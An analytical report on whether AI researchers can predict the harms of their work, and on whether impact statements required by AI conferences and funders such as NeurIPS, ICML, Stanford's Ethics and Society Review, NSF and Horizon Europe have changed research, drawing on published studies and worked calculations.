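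Language models can produce such lists without a panel. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2024) trained models on harms reported by 266 news outlets in 30 countries. A small model trained this way covered some kinds of harm that GPT-4, a much larger model, missed. They judged the output on coherence, structure, relevance and plausibility. Today's models are far more capable and would surely write better lists, but a plausible harm may still never happen.

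### More harms or the right ones

None of these studies checked which harms later occurred, so they show that people can list more harms with help, but not that they can predict harms better. A longer list can include more of the harms that occur even though a smaller share of its predictions are right. For example, if a piece of research eventually leads to eight harms, the researchers might list ten possible harms on their own and get three right, but list forty with a language model and get five right.

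| | Authors alone | With a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Harms listed | 10 | 40 |
| Listed harms that happened | 3 | 5 |
| Share of the list that was right | 30% | 12.5% |
| Share of actual harms foreseen | 37.5% | 62.5% |

The longer list is better for someone who can quickly check forty possibilities, but worse for a research group that only has time to guard against five, unless somebody also ranks the harms. Environmental impact statements have the same problem. They miss few kinds of harm, but the important ones are hard to find among the minor ones.

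Researchers could quickly test whether harms are foreseeable by asking a language model to predict the consequences of published papers. For the test to be fair, those consequences must have come after the model's training data ends, or still be in the future. A model given papers from 2020 has probably read about what followed.

### The case of image generators

In December 2021 Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues posted *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, which described a way to train and run image generators with much less computing power. The paper included a short discussion of societal impact. In August 2022 Stability AI and its partners, including some of the same researchers, released Stable Diffusion, which was based on the method and which anyone could download.

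The table compares the warnings in the paper with some of what had happened by the end of 2023.

| Warning in the paper | What happened | How good was the forecast? |
|---|---|---|
| Faked images, which mostly affect women | The research company Graphika counted 24 million visitors in one month to 34 services offering fake nude images | Right about the harm and the victims, with no estimate of scale |
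| Easier misinformation and spam | Fake news pictures spread, though some of the best known came from other programs | Too vague to be wrong |
| Models might reveal their training images, to an unknown extent | Researchers extracted about a hundred near-copies from Stable Diffusion | Right, and honest about the uncertainty |
| Models may repeat or worsen biases in their data | Researchers found strong racial and gender stereotypes in the pictures | Right |
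| None | Offenders made sexual images of children | Missed |
| None | Artists sued over the use of their work in training | Missed, though the parties dispute whether it was a wrong |

By the standards of the environmental audits, this is a respectable result for a few sentences. The harm can also be linked fairly well to the paper's method, which reduced the computing power that diffusion models need. Graphika thought fake nudes had increased mainly because open-source diffusion models had become better and more available. But the successful warnings mostly described harms that already existed. People had been making fake sexual images of women for years, and the authors cited work on the problem.

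The most serious omission was child sexual abuse imagery. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove such imagery, found that users of a single forum had posted more than 20,000 AI-generated images in a month. Its analysts judged nearly 3,000 of them criminal. Computer vision researchers may not have thought of this use, but it would hardly have surprised a child protection specialist. Britain had extended its law to computer-made abuse images in 1994. A panel that included one such specialist would probably have done more good than a longer questionnaire for authors.

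The licence for Stable Diffusion prohibited using it to exploit or harm minors, and the software included a filter for sexual images. Naming the harm was not enough, because users could ignore the licence and switch off the filter. In November 2022 Stability AI released a second version trained on data with most sexual images removed. This was a stronger safeguard, but anyone could keep a copy of the earlier version. The company could have filtered the training data this way before the first release, even without knowing how many people would misuse the model.

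### Help without accurate predictions

That possibility supports a reply to the sceptics that Culhane himself gave after finding so many vague forecasts. He argued that Congress passed NEPA to get agencies to think about consequences and let outsiders examine their plans, not to give evaluators good numbers to test. Agencies can do both while predicting badly. *Towards increasing the utility of follow-up in Canadian EA* makes a related argument for checking whether a project achieved the environmental results people wanted, rather than whether it turned out as predicted.

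In one of Culhane's cases, the Boston channel project required blasting close to oil tanks on the shore. The Corps promised to keep the vibration at the nearest building to 0.5 inches per second and to measure every blast. Over 36 days, only three readings exceeded half the limit. The highest was 0.53, slightly over the limit and about the same as the 0.52 produced by a small child jumping on a carpeted floor in the same house. The engineers didn't need an exact forecast because they could measure each blast against the limit and use less explosive in the next one.

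Culhane rated 22 of the 35 forecasts about measures to reduce harm as close, compared with 65 of all 239 forecasts in the audit. The forecasts about these measures were promises about what an agency itself would do, which is easier to predict than outside events. AI researchers could likewise promise to remove certain data, warn a company before publishing an attack, or review reports of misuse every six months, and a funder could check whether they had done so.

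The reply is weaker when nobody can act on what the monitoring finds. Tsuda raises this objection to letting agencies adjust a project as they learn, since adjustments do little good if the damage is irreversible. Researchers who run a model on their own servers can respond to misuse, but those who have published the model's files can do little more than record it. Foresight matters much more for researchers who publish, even if they can foresee only the kind of harm.

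### Scoring the forecasts

A conference or funder could find out in about three years whether AI researchers can predict harms. It could take 300 papers and ask their authors for five forecasts per paper, each with a probability and a date. An acceptable forecast might be "There is a 10% chance that, by December 31, 2029, a court or police force will have publicly linked our released code to a fraud." "Criminals may misuse this method" would not qualify. The forecasts should be confidential, so that they do not give ideas to criminals or evidence to people who want to sue the researchers.

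A language model, a panel of outsiders and a few specialists in fraud or abuse would give probabilities for the same events. When the date arrived, judges who did not know who had made each forecast would decide which events had occurred. They could then calculate each forecast's Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% for a harm that never occurred would score 0.8² = 0.64, and a forecast of 10% would score 0.01.

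The comparison must include a forecaster who knows nothing about the papers. If 5% of the harms happen, someone who answers 5% every time will have an average Brier score of 0.0475, which looks excellent. Authors would have to score lower than that to show that they knew anything specific about their own work. With 1,500 forecasts, about 75 harms would happen, enough to detect a large advantage but perhaps not a small one.

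The judges should also search for harms that no one had forecast, since authors could otherwise score well by choosing easy questions. An author who predicts a harm and then prevents it would also look like a bad forecaster. To limit this problem, authors could give one probability of harm if the work is released as planned and another if it is released with a named safeguard, and the judges would score the forecast that matches the actual release.

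Some harms take longer than three years to appear, and many frauds never reach a court. But the main misuses of image generators were visible within two years of the paper. If the specialists beat the know-nothing forecaster and authors did not, conferences should ask the specialists to predict the harms and ask authors only what they will do about them.

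## Did statements attached to AI papers change the research?

A forecast of harm is useful only if somebody changes the work because of it. Since 2020, thousands of AI researchers have had to write about the possible harms of their papers, so there is now some direct evidence on whether doing so led them to change the papers.

### From a proposal to a requirement

In 2018 the computer scientist Brent Hecht and several colleagues proposed that peer reviewers expect every computing paper to discuss its bad effects on society as well as its good ones. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, describe the aims as making harms more visible to other researchers and encouraging them to think about how to reduce those harms.

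NeurIPS took up the idea in early 2020 and required every submission to include a section on the work's broader impact. The section did not count towards the page limit, and in very theoretical papers it could state that the question did not apply. The conference said it would not reject a paper solely because of this section, but its call for papers also said that it might reject papers for ethical reasons. Nanayakkara and colleagues thought that this invited confusion. About 9% of submissions left the section out, and authors had to add it if the conference accepted their paper.

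The requirement lasted one year. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) reports that the next year's programme chairs reviewed it and concluded that authors wanted more guidance and more freedom in how they discussed impacts. The chairs replaced the section with a checklist that also covers topics such as reproducibility. Authors had to state whether they had discussed negative societal impacts, but they didn't have to include the discussion.

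By contrast, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) required an impact statement in every paper by 2024. Jessica Hullman, who had helped study the NeurIPS statements, noted this requirement in *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement* (2024).

### The rules in 2026

An author can now satisfy the rules of all the main venues without naming any harms. The table compares the rules of NeurIPS (2026), ICML, ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations) and ACL Rolling Review, the shared reviewing system for the main conferences on language processing. The ICLR rules are those for papers submitted in September 2026.

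| Venue | What authors must provide | What happens if they write nothing useful |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | A checklist with a question on societal impact | Answering "no" is typically not a reason to reject the paper; if authors ignore a possible misuse, the area chair can ask for a revision or reject |
| ICML | An impact statement | Authors may paste in two sentences that the conference supplies; reviewers can still flag the paper for ethics review |
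| ICLR | An acknowledgement of the code of ethics; an ethics statement is only recommended | Nothing, unless a reviewer suspects a violation of the code |
| ACL Rolling Review | A checklist with a question on risks, and a section on limitations | A "no" with a reason is acceptable; authors who systematically give no reasons face rejection without review |

Conferences penalize a missing form more reliably than an empty one. NeurIPS rejects papers without the checklist before review, and ACL Rolling Review does the same to papers without a limitations section.

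In ICML's two sentences, authors state that their work has many potential consequences, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". The conference intends them for papers whose consequences are already well known, and warns authors that ethics reviewers will see the statement if anyone flags the paper. They work somewhat like a categorical exclusion under NEPA, since they spare most authors a study that would find little. But an agency has to show that its project belongs to a class it defined in advance. ICML has defined no such classes, so authors decide for themselves whether they qualify.

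NeurIPS has also made it harder to include a long discussion of harms. In 2020 the statement was outside the page limit, but a discussion in the main text now counts towards the nine pages and leaves less room for results. Authors can put it in the supplement instead, but reviewers do not have to read the supplement.

The conferences are stricter about conduct. NeurIPS refuses research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal, and it can withdraw a paper's publication status if it later finds a violation of its code. At NeurIPS and ICML, ethics reviewers can only advise, but the programme chairs can reject a paper on ethical grounds in extreme cases. The ACL Ethics Committee tells ordinary reviewers that they may also reject papers for ethical reasons.

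The language conferences now publish each accepted paper's completed checklist with the paper, which makes the answers easier to check. ACL Rolling Review announced the rule in *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025). Conferences on responsible AI were slow to adopt impact statements themselves. In *Responsible AI Research Needs Impact Statements Too*, Olteanu, Ekstrand and colleagues (2023) found that none of four such venues explicitly enforced a requirement to discuss a paper's possible harms.

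### What authors wrote

Ashurst and colleagues collected the statements from all 1,898 papers in the NeurIPS 2020 proceedings. The mean length was 169 words and the median 138. In 10% of the papers, the statement was an opt-out, such as "not applicable". The share was 25% for theory papers and 2% for applications papers, so three-quarters of theory papers had some kind of statement even though the conference had said they could omit it.

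The longest statement, 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on the language model GPT-3. It alone raised the average for language papers from 223 words to 340. Computer vision papers averaged only 166 words, even though the field produces tools for surveillance and faking images.

Nanayakkara and colleagues read a random sample of 300 statements and recorded which consequences the authors mentioned. Efficiency was the most common, appearing in 30% of statements, and authors mostly treated it as a technical benefit. Bias or fairness appeared in 24%, privacy in 19%, the environment in 10% and jobs in 6%. Some authors described only benefits, and others added a brief warning at the end. One team working on reinforcement learning, which trains software by trial and error, listed the benefits of its method and then remarked that the military might use it, as it might use any such method.

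Other authors argued that their papers only improved on things people could already do, so they were unlikely to make misuse easier. This argument has the same weakness as calling one power plant's share of world emissions negligible.

*Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (Abuhamad and Rheault, 2020) surveyed 50 researchers, about three-quarters of whom had submitted a paper. The vast majority of those who submitted had spent less than two hours on the statement, and 84% had written it without help from anyone but their co-authors. More than 75% thought the conference had ignored the statements completely. One respondent wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels", though others valued being made to think. The survey was small and distributed through social media and mailing lists, so its percentages are rough, but two hours or less is about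 what one would expect for a 138-word paragraph.

The clearest effect of the requirement appeared when NeurIPS dropped it. *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2022) found a discussion of societal impact in 32.9% of the 2021 papers, compared with 90% the year before. The 2021 figure comes from a search for key phrases, and a check of a dozen papers the search had rejected found no missed discussions. A sample of twelve cannot rule out that as many as one in five of the rejected papers did discuss impact, but even then the total would be under half. So perhaps half of all authors write about impact only when they have to. Dutch and British practitioners said much the same about environmental assessments.

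Liu and colleagues then read 231 of the 2021 statements closely. In 26 of them (11%), authors proposed a way to reduce a harm, and in five (2.2%) they said they had carried one out. If the same share held for all 768 statements, about 17 of that year's 2,334 papers (0.7%) would have included such a measure. The statements may not have caused even those measures. For example, one team wrote that it had proposed a faster algorithm because training its kind of model used a lot of energy, but AI researchers publish faster algorithms anyway.

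### What ethics review changed

NeurIPS also introduced ethics review in 2020. Reviewers could flag papers, and the conference sent flagged papers with strong technical reviews to ethics advisers. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) reports that 13 of more than 9,000 submissions reached the advisers. The conference rejected four of these and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the impact section or removed problematic datasets.

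The advisers reviewed thirteen papers, about one for every 146 the conference accepted. They saw only about one in 700 submissions, but that figure makes the review look rarer than it was, because the conference would have rejected most of the other papers anyway.

Removing a dataset changes the research, because the authors have to drop some results or repeat the experiments with other data, while revising the impact section changes only the text. A rejection changes neither, because the authors have already done the work and can post it online. Even if all seven conditions had concerned datasets, the review would have changed the research in fewer than one submission in 1,000.

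NeurIPS sent about twenty times as many papers to ethics review in 2021 as in 2020, and it made clear that it could reject a paper on ethical grounds alone. Liu and colleagues analysed all 96 public ethics reviews, which covered 50 papers. The reviews of another 215 papers, all rejected, stayed private. In 64 of the 96 public reviews, the reviewer recommended adding something to the paper, usually more discussion or documentation. Only six recommended removing something.

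Those six included the most substantial changes. One reviewer wanted the authors to drop experiments that predicted whether a person was attractive. Another objected to the use of a collection of 80 million small images that its creators had withdrawn, and the authors agreed to use other data. They said they had chosen the collection because an earlier paper had used it. A reviewer who knew about the withdrawal could easily correct this, just as a local resident can tell engineers that a site floods in spring.

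Authors replied to 56 of the reviews and were willing each time to adopt at least some of the suggestions. Agreeing takes little effort when the suggestion is to add a paragraph. The public reviews may also understate what ethics review achieved, because they mainly cover accepted papers, and the worst cases were probably among the 215.

Some ethics reviewers excused a paper because its problems were common. One argued that people could misuse any image generator of that type, so the concern was no reason to reject this paper. Another thought that a single team should not have to answer for a questionable dataset that many others used. Both were being fair to the authors, but reviewers who consider one paper at a time can use this reasoning to excuse every paper that shares a common problem.

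### Which mechanisms are present

Environmental review changed projects when the design was still unfinished, or when designers wanted to avoid a costlier review, worked alongside specialists, or heard from informed outsiders. These conditions are mostly absent at AI conferences.

Authors have usually completed their research by the time they submit it, so a conference can only intervene afterwards, as Prunkl and colleagues point out. Conference rules also limit what authors can change. NeurIPS does not let them submit a revised paper during the review. ICML lets them revise an accepted paper only if its essential content stays the same, and a similar rule would have prevented the county from moving its road.

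A dispute at a computer networking conference in 2015 shows what reviewers can do once a study is finished. Researchers studying internet censorship had used the browsers of thousands of people around the world, without their knowledge or consent, to test which websites the browsers could reach. After a long debate, the organisers published the paper with a note at the top that warned readers about the ethical problem, but by then it was too late to ask the users for consent.

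For AI research, ethics review is the closest equivalent to the full environmental impact statement, which an agency avoids by reducing a project's damage. But the easiest way for an author to avoid ethics review is to write nothing that might alarm a reviewer. NeurIPS tries to counter this by telling reviewers to reward authors who are open about possible harms. Authors may not count on that reward, since almost 90% of those in Abuhamad and Rheault's survey found it unclear how reviewers would assess the statements.

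Few authors have a specialist in the room, and some in the survey felt unqualified to write the statement.

Outsiders seldom see a paper in time to object. ICML keeps submissions confidential during review, but ICLR holds a two-week public discussion in which anyone who logs in can comment under their own name. Authors can revise their papers until the discussion ends. A bank's fraud department could use it to warn about a paper on copying voices, but would first have to find the paper among thousands of others, and the authors would not have to answer.

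### The next project

A statement written too late to change one project may still influence the next. Researchers who had to write about surveillance in 2020 may have chosen a different topic in 2022, or asked for people's consent before filming them. Prunkl and colleagues hoped that requiring statements would eventually lead researchers to steer their work towards benefiting society. Ashurst and colleagues add that researchers writing statements in 2020 had little guidance and few examples, so a single year could not show what statements might achieve.

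The NeurIPS requirement had very little chance to influence what authors chose to study. NeurIPS announced it in the same year that the papers were due, when many authors must already have chosen their topics, and dropped the separate section the following year. ICML has kept its requirement for longer, so its authors have had time to plan for it, but they also know that they can meet it with two ready-made sentences.

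The early signs are not encouraging. Most authors did not keep writing statements after the one year in which they were compulsory. One respondent to Abuhamad and Rheault's survey expected statements to become "pro forma with time", because authors could copy from earlier papers. Liu and colleagues raise a worse possibility, that researchers who repeatedly write that harms are out of their control will believe it more firmly. Both predictions are guesses, because none of the four studies followed the same authors from one project to the next.

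### Hours, boilerplate and machine-written statements

NeurIPS had more than 9,000 submissions in 2020 and more than 21,000 in 2025. Suppose that a conference receives 20,000 papers, that the authors of each spend one hour on the statement, and that three reviewers spend five minutes each reading it. The total is

20,000 × 1 hour + 20,000 × 3 × 5 minutes = 25,000 hours,

or about 14 years of full-time work. For each paper, however, it is an hour and a quarter, which is roughly 0.1% of a project that took 1,000 hours. The complaint of one respondent that statements are "one more burden" on overworked researchers is fair mainly because there are so many other burdens. In 2026 NeurIPS authors also complete the rest of the checklist and, if the conference accepts their paper, disclose their funding and competing interests and write a summary for the public. Olteanu and colleagues warn that researchers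 who face too many requirements may stop taking any of them seriously.

Whether 25,000 hours is too much depends on how many papers the statements improve. If they improve one paper in 1,000, each improvement takes 1,250 hours. If they improve three in 100, each takes about 42 hours, which would be well worth it for a change that prevents serious harm.

Boilerplate makes impact statements easier to write, and for general training methods it is often the honest answer. But researchers whose work poses an obvious danger can paste in the same two sentences instead of describing it.

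Hullman suggested a way to make the statements more substantive without asking authors to become ethicists. Authors would discuss possible harms alongside related research and cite experts who had already studied the harms of similar technology. AI researchers know how to survey earlier work, and they often start well before the deadline. A reader objected in the comments that authors would rush to find any citation and then copy it from paper to paper.

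That objection is stronger now that language models can supply both the paragraph and the citations. The conferences allow this within limits. ICML lets authors write with AI tools but may treat low-quality AI-generated content as misconduct. ICLR requires authors to disclose how they used AI, and provides a sample disclosure too. EMNLP's *Call for Main Conference Papers* permits AI help with writing, but the conference may reject a paper written entirely by AI.

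The evidence on how carefully authors check impact statements is indirect. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) rejected more than 100 papers it had already accepted for its 2026 conference because they cited literature that does not exist, regardless of whether a person or a language model had made up the references. Authors who do not check a reference list that other researchers use are unlikely to check an impact statement that they expect nobody to read.

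If the benefit of a statement comes from preparing it, as Gerrard thinks, authors who have a language model write it lose most of that benefit. Reviewers may not make up for the loss, since NeurIPS planned an experiment for 2026 in which each reviewer could use a language model on some papers. One model could then write a statement and another assess it. Authors would gain more by asking a model about possible harms at the start of a project, when the answer could still affect the research.

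### The missing experiment

Another comment on Hullman's post proposed testing this directly: NeurIPS would exempt a random half of its papers from the requirement and see a year later whether their effects on society were any worse. The chairs have experience with such trials, since they run randomised experiments on reviewing every year. But assigning exemptions at random when papers are submitted would be too late to change the research, such as which data the authors collected six months earlier. Researchers in both halves would have worked under the same expectations, so the trial could find no difference even if the prospect of writing a statement changes many projects.

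The conference would therefore have to decide before the research starts which projects need a statement. It could recruit research groups and ask each to file a one-page plan for every new project. It would tell a random half of the groups that they must write a statement and promise the other half an exemption. The first draft would be due before a group collects data or runs its main experiments. NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR would all have to honour the exemption, because groups submit to whichever conference has the next deadline.

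As in the experiment on timing, judges would compare each project's plan with its outcome without knowing which half the project belonged to. They would count a project as changed only if the group had altered its data, methods or release in a way that made some plausible harm less likely. They would have to include projects that never became papers, since dropping a dangerous project is the biggest change a group can make.

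Suppose that 5% of projects change in this way without a statement, and that the requirement raises the share to 8%. Both rates are hypothetical. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, the experiment needs this many projects in each half:

n = (1.960 + 0.842)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.08 × 0.92) ÷ (0.08 − 0.05)²

n = 7.851 × 0.1211 ÷ 0.0009 ≈ 1,056

That is about 1,060 projects per half. The 1.960 comes from the significance level and the 0.842 from the 80% chance of detection. The terms 0.05 × 0.95 and 0.08 × 0.92 measure how much the results vary by chance. Small effects take many more projects to detect because the formula divides by the square of the difference. If the requirement raised the share only to 6.5%, each half would need nearly 3,800 projects.

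Even the larger effect would require somewhat more projects than this, because projects in the same group tend to resemble each other. With five projects per group and a correlation of 0.05 between them, the sample has to grow by a factor of 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.2, to about 1,270 projects from 254 groups in each half. Assigning individual projects instead of whole groups would avoid this increase, but colleagues talk, and a researcher who had just written a statement for one project would remember it while planning the next.

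Defenders of statements are counting on that kind of learning. To look for it, the conference could keep every group in the same half for three years and have the judges rate the plans each group files in the third year. If the groups that write statements had begun to propose safer projects, the defenders would be right about the long run. The experiment would still underestimate the effect if new habits spread to the exempt groups, and the volunteers may already be more conscientious than other researchers.

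A conference that cannot recruit 500 groups could still run the easier trial at submission if it measured only what authors can change then, such as whether they release a model and with what safeguards.

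## Do statements required for funding change the research?

A funder can ask about harms before researchers have collected any data, and it can withhold funding until it gets a satisfactory answer. A conference reviews finished work, and authors it rejects can submit the same paper elsewhere. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) examines the review histories of 25 papers that ICLR reviewers had flagged on ethical grounds and that the conference did not publish. Their authors often made some concessions while the reviewers could still change their scores, then left those concessions out of the version they sent to the next venue.

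### How Stanford's review works

American universities already have institutional review boards (IRBs), committees that protect the people who take part in studies. Under federal rules, these boards should not consider how applying the results may affect society. A group that trains a model on public data may therefore never deal with an ethics committee.

In 2020 several Stanford professors set up the Ethics and Society Review (ESR) to fill that gap. They partnered with the university's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), which funds Stanford researchers and agreed to withhold grant money until the review was complete. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes how the review works.

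Applicants first write a statement of about one page on the harms their project might lead to. The template, Stanford's *Ethics and Society Review (ESR) Statement*, suggests that they describe each risk, the principle researchers in their field should follow to reduce it, and what this project will do to follow that principle. For example, a team whose sensors might help employers spy on their staff could promise to keep all the data on the wearer's own device. In early versions, applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely, so the organisers began to require specific precautions.

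HAI then judges the science and forwards only the proposals it wants to fund to the panel. At least two panel members read each proposal, one from the same broad field as the proposal and one from a different field. Members of the first panel came from nine departments, including computer science, medicine, history and philosophy. Each reader scores their concern from 1 to 5 and writes comments, but applicants see only the comments. The panel meets to discuss the most worrying proposals.

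If the panel has little concern, the applicants receive the comments and don't have to do anything more. Otherwise they have to reply in writing, and a chair passes the reply back to the readers or arranges a meeting. Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review* says this exchange takes one to two weeks and that the replies, with any precautions the team commits to, become addenda to the original statement. The panel then sends its recommendation to HAI. The panel can advise against funding, but HAI's leadership makes the final decision.

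One of the larger projects planned AI tutors for schools. The panel asked whether the software would replace teachers, and whether a system rewarded for keeping students engaged would concentrate on those unlikely to drop out anyway. The team committed to designing the software for classrooms with a teacher present, testing it with diverse groups of students, and consulting experts on educational equity.

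The panel wanted a project on sensing stress at work to include design features that would stop employers or governments from misusing the sensors. The team explained how it would protect its data, and eventually agreed to describe the privacy features of its design in every paper. This weaker promise might influence other engineers, but it would not stop an employer from buying a version without those features.

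### What changed in the first year

The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year and asked for a reply on 16: all six large grants and 10 of the 35 small ones (29%). It eventually supported all 41. Panel members raised a risk that the applicants had not mentioned in 26 of the 35 small projects, but suggested a specific precaution in only six.

Bernstein and colleagues then surveyed the researchers with small grants and received responses covering 23 of the 35 projects. Of those who answered, 58% (95% confidence interval 37% to 77%) said the review had influenced the design of their project. Among those who had to reply to the panel, the share was 67%. All respondents were willing to go through the review again. If the review influenced none of the twelve projects that did not respond, the overall share falls to about 38%.

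The interviews were less encouraging. Four of the 16 researchers could name a concrete change they had made. One engineering team had planned to study how buildings affect people's well-being, and was now considering making privacy its main research question. Another changed how it worked with local experts. Six more researchers were at too early a stage to report changes but expected the review to shape their work. Five saw no effect, and the last said the panel's comments might have changed something if the team had not already collected the data in question.

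The share reporting a change was 58% in the survey and 25% in the interviews, where interviewees had to say what the change was. The Dutch ministries had found a similar gap between what the documents showed and what the people involved reported.

Even the 25% figure comes from self-reports, collected in interviews between December 2020 and February 2021, long before most projects had results. The study had no comparison group, and a few applicants had chosen this grant programme because it included an ethics review. People who had designed the review also designed and published the evaluation, although they brought in researchers from outside the ESR and HAI faculty to do the interviews.

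One engineer's account fits Gerrard's view that preparing an impact statement has more effect than reading it. The Stanford team knew that a panel would read its page and did not want to look foolish, so it spent two hours thinking of harmful ways to use its technology. NeurIPS authors spent about as long on their statements, but only after finishing the research. If the Stanford team changed its plan that afternoon, the change would not appear in a count of the proposals the panel sent back.

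### The programme since 2021

The review has continued, and Stanford HAI (2024) reported that it had covered more than 160 proposals from over 250 researchers, worth $67 million in AI-related grants. The risks it found most often were bias (80% of HAI projects), deliberate misuse (61%) and making existing inequalities worse (60%). These figures measure people's concerns and don't include how many projects changed. The 2021 study remains the main evidence of changes to projects.

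HAI still required the statement in August 2026. Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants* offered about 25 grants of up to $75,000, and the ethics statement took up one page of a three-page proposal. Winners must send a final report within 30 days of finishing, covering their findings, impact, future plans and publications. The call does not require them to report whether they took the precautions they had promised. Bernstein and colleagues had planned to ask about this in annual reports, and for a one-year grant the final report would be the obvious place to ask.

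### The National Science Foundation

The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds research in nearly every science, has judged proposals since 1997 on intellectual merit and "broader impacts", meaning the benefits to society. The NeurIPS section has a similar name, but NSF applicants are expected to sell their project. Prunkl and colleagues noted that funders' wording gives applicants little incentive to mention harm. Do, Pang and colleagues wrote in *That's important, but* (2023) that researchers mostly use these statements to advertise. The philosopher Adam Briggle went further and called the broader impacts criterion a "sleight of hand", because it seems to hold scientists to account while treating every impact as positive.

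These are mostly judgments by people who know the system. A survey for the National Science Board, which sets NSF's policies, provides better evidence of how NSF's own staff treat the broader impacts criterion. In the survey, 61% of staff said they gave more weight to intellectual merit, and 5% said they gave more to broader impacts. While 96% found it clear how to assess intellectual merit, only 53% said the same of broader impacts. In 2025 the Board recommended keeping the criterion and renaming it "Societal Benefits".

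Section 10343 of the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 had already given NSF 24 months to require proposals to address "ethical and societal considerations" where they apply. Applicants may describe foreseeable risks, including products that others could misuse, and explain how they would reduce them. David Guston, who had directed a research centre on nanotechnology and society, wrote in *Making the Most of the "Ethical and Societal Considerations"* (2023) that Congress had never before asked this of everything NSF funds.

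An applicant can meet this duty by asserting that no such risks are apparent, much as an ICML author can paste in two sentences. The considerations count towards the award only as far as NSF's director thinks necessary. But unlike conference requirements, the section directs NSF to encourage researchers to update their answers in annual reports, when they know more and can still change course.

The deadline passed on August 9, 2024. That December, NSF was still collecting suggestions through its *Request for Information on the CHIPS and Science Act Section 10343*. NSF had planned a new edition of its proposal guide for the 2026 fiscal year but postponed it because a presidential order on grantmaking meant the government-wide rules would change first (NSF, *Implementation of Policy Changes to Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures Guide*, 2026). In July, NSF (2026) presented a draft replacement,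 which it hoped to issue in the first half or so of the fiscal year starting that October. The main changes listed in Cobb's *NSF Proposes Sweeping Revision to PAPPG* (2026) do not include a statement about societal harm.

NSF can change its rules between editions of its guide. It used a supplement to the existing guide to carry out a different section of the same Act, one that bars grants to universities that have contracts with Confucius Institutes, the Chinese government's language and culture centres. The delay over section 10343 is therefore partly a matter of priorities. More than two years after the deadline, applicants apparently still work under rules that cover only benefits. Section 10343 sets no penalty for missing the deadline, so the delay is consistent with the view that procedural duties need an enforcer.

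In 2024, Stanford HAI advised NSF to add one or two reviewers with expertise in societal harm to its existing panels. The proposal was modest, but NSF now has less capacity to carry it out. FABBS's *National Science Board Convenes* (2026) reports that the agency has lost over 35% of its staff. According to COSSA's *National Science Board Releases Anticipated Merit Review Report*, NSF has also, since December 2025, required only two outside reviews of a proposal instead of three and made panels optional.

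### The European Union

The EU asks more of its applicants. Under Horizon 2020, every applicant filled in a checklist of ethical issues and had to explain any they declared in an annex. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* describes the ethics review of proposals in line for funding under two of the programme's schemes. In one scheme, staff checked proposals that seemed to raise no issues, while in the other, most proposals went straight to outside experts. At least two independent experts screened each proposal sent to them, and serious or complex cases got a longer assessment.

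Horizon Europe, which replaced that programme in 2021 and runs until 2027, kept the self-assessment and added a separate heading for AI. Applicants must say whether they will develop or use AI and, if so, how they will deal with problems such as discrimination or harm to society. The experts can attach conditions, which become obligations in the grant agreement, so a European team that promised to blur faces and didn't would be breaking a contract. Stanford's published call has no step that makes such conditions part of a grant agreement.

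| Funder in 2026 | What applicants write about harm | Who reads it | What the funder can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI | One page on risks and precautions | At least two academics from different fields | Hold the grant until the review ends |
| NSF, current practice | Nothing specific; they describe benefits | NSF staff and outside reviewers | Refuse the grant, mostly on scientific merit |
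| NSF, under section 10343 | Foreseeable risks and precautions, or an assertion that there are none | NSF, with comments from peer reviewers | Count the answer in its decision, if the director thinks it necessary |
| Horizon Europe | A checklist that includes AI, with an explanation of any issue | EU staff and independent experts | Refuse clearance, or write conditions into the grant |

### Objections to review by funders

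Applicants may promise whatever they think a panel wants to hear. The tutoring team's promises sounded good, but nobody has published an account of whether the team kept them. A funder can address this more easily than a conference can, by asking for promises that can be checked and withholding part of the money until someone has checked them. Withholding 10% of a $75,000 grant would put $7,500 at stake, enough to make a team review what it had promised.

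A panel that includes historians and philosophers will also get some of the science wrong. At Stanford, the panel asked a team studying sea levels how it would share its findings with nearby indigenous communities. The researchers explained in one email that sea level does not change more for communities close to an ice sheet, and the panel accepted this. Missing a technical danger would be worse, and pairing each outsider with someone from the applicants' broad field only partly guards against that.

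But panels can be useful without knowing more than the applicants. Another Stanford team was building software to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic, and realised, with the help of examples in the template, that someone could use it to design poisons. The team proposed to publish the intended uses and monitor how people used the software. The panel thought this was too little for such a tempting tool, and it did not need to know more chemistry than the team to see that a notice about intended uses would not deter someone who wanted to make poisons. The researchers then consulted federal policymakers, companies and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate, and came back for more help. This led the ESR to write a framework for preventing the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

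Two hours is little work for a team with a multimillion-dollar grant and an ethicist nearby, but it is a larger share of the work on a junior professor's three-page proposal. If 150 teams compete for HAI's 25 grants and each spends two hours on its statement, the 125 unsuccessful teams will spend 250 hours on statements that no panel reads. HAI could ask only the finalists for a statement, but the other applicants would then lose the benefit of thinking about harm while planning, and many of them will do the research with other funding. Asking everyone is probably still right when the statement is only one page. No interviewee in Bernstein and colleagues' study wanted a shorter statement, though nearly all said they had no time for a more burdensome process.

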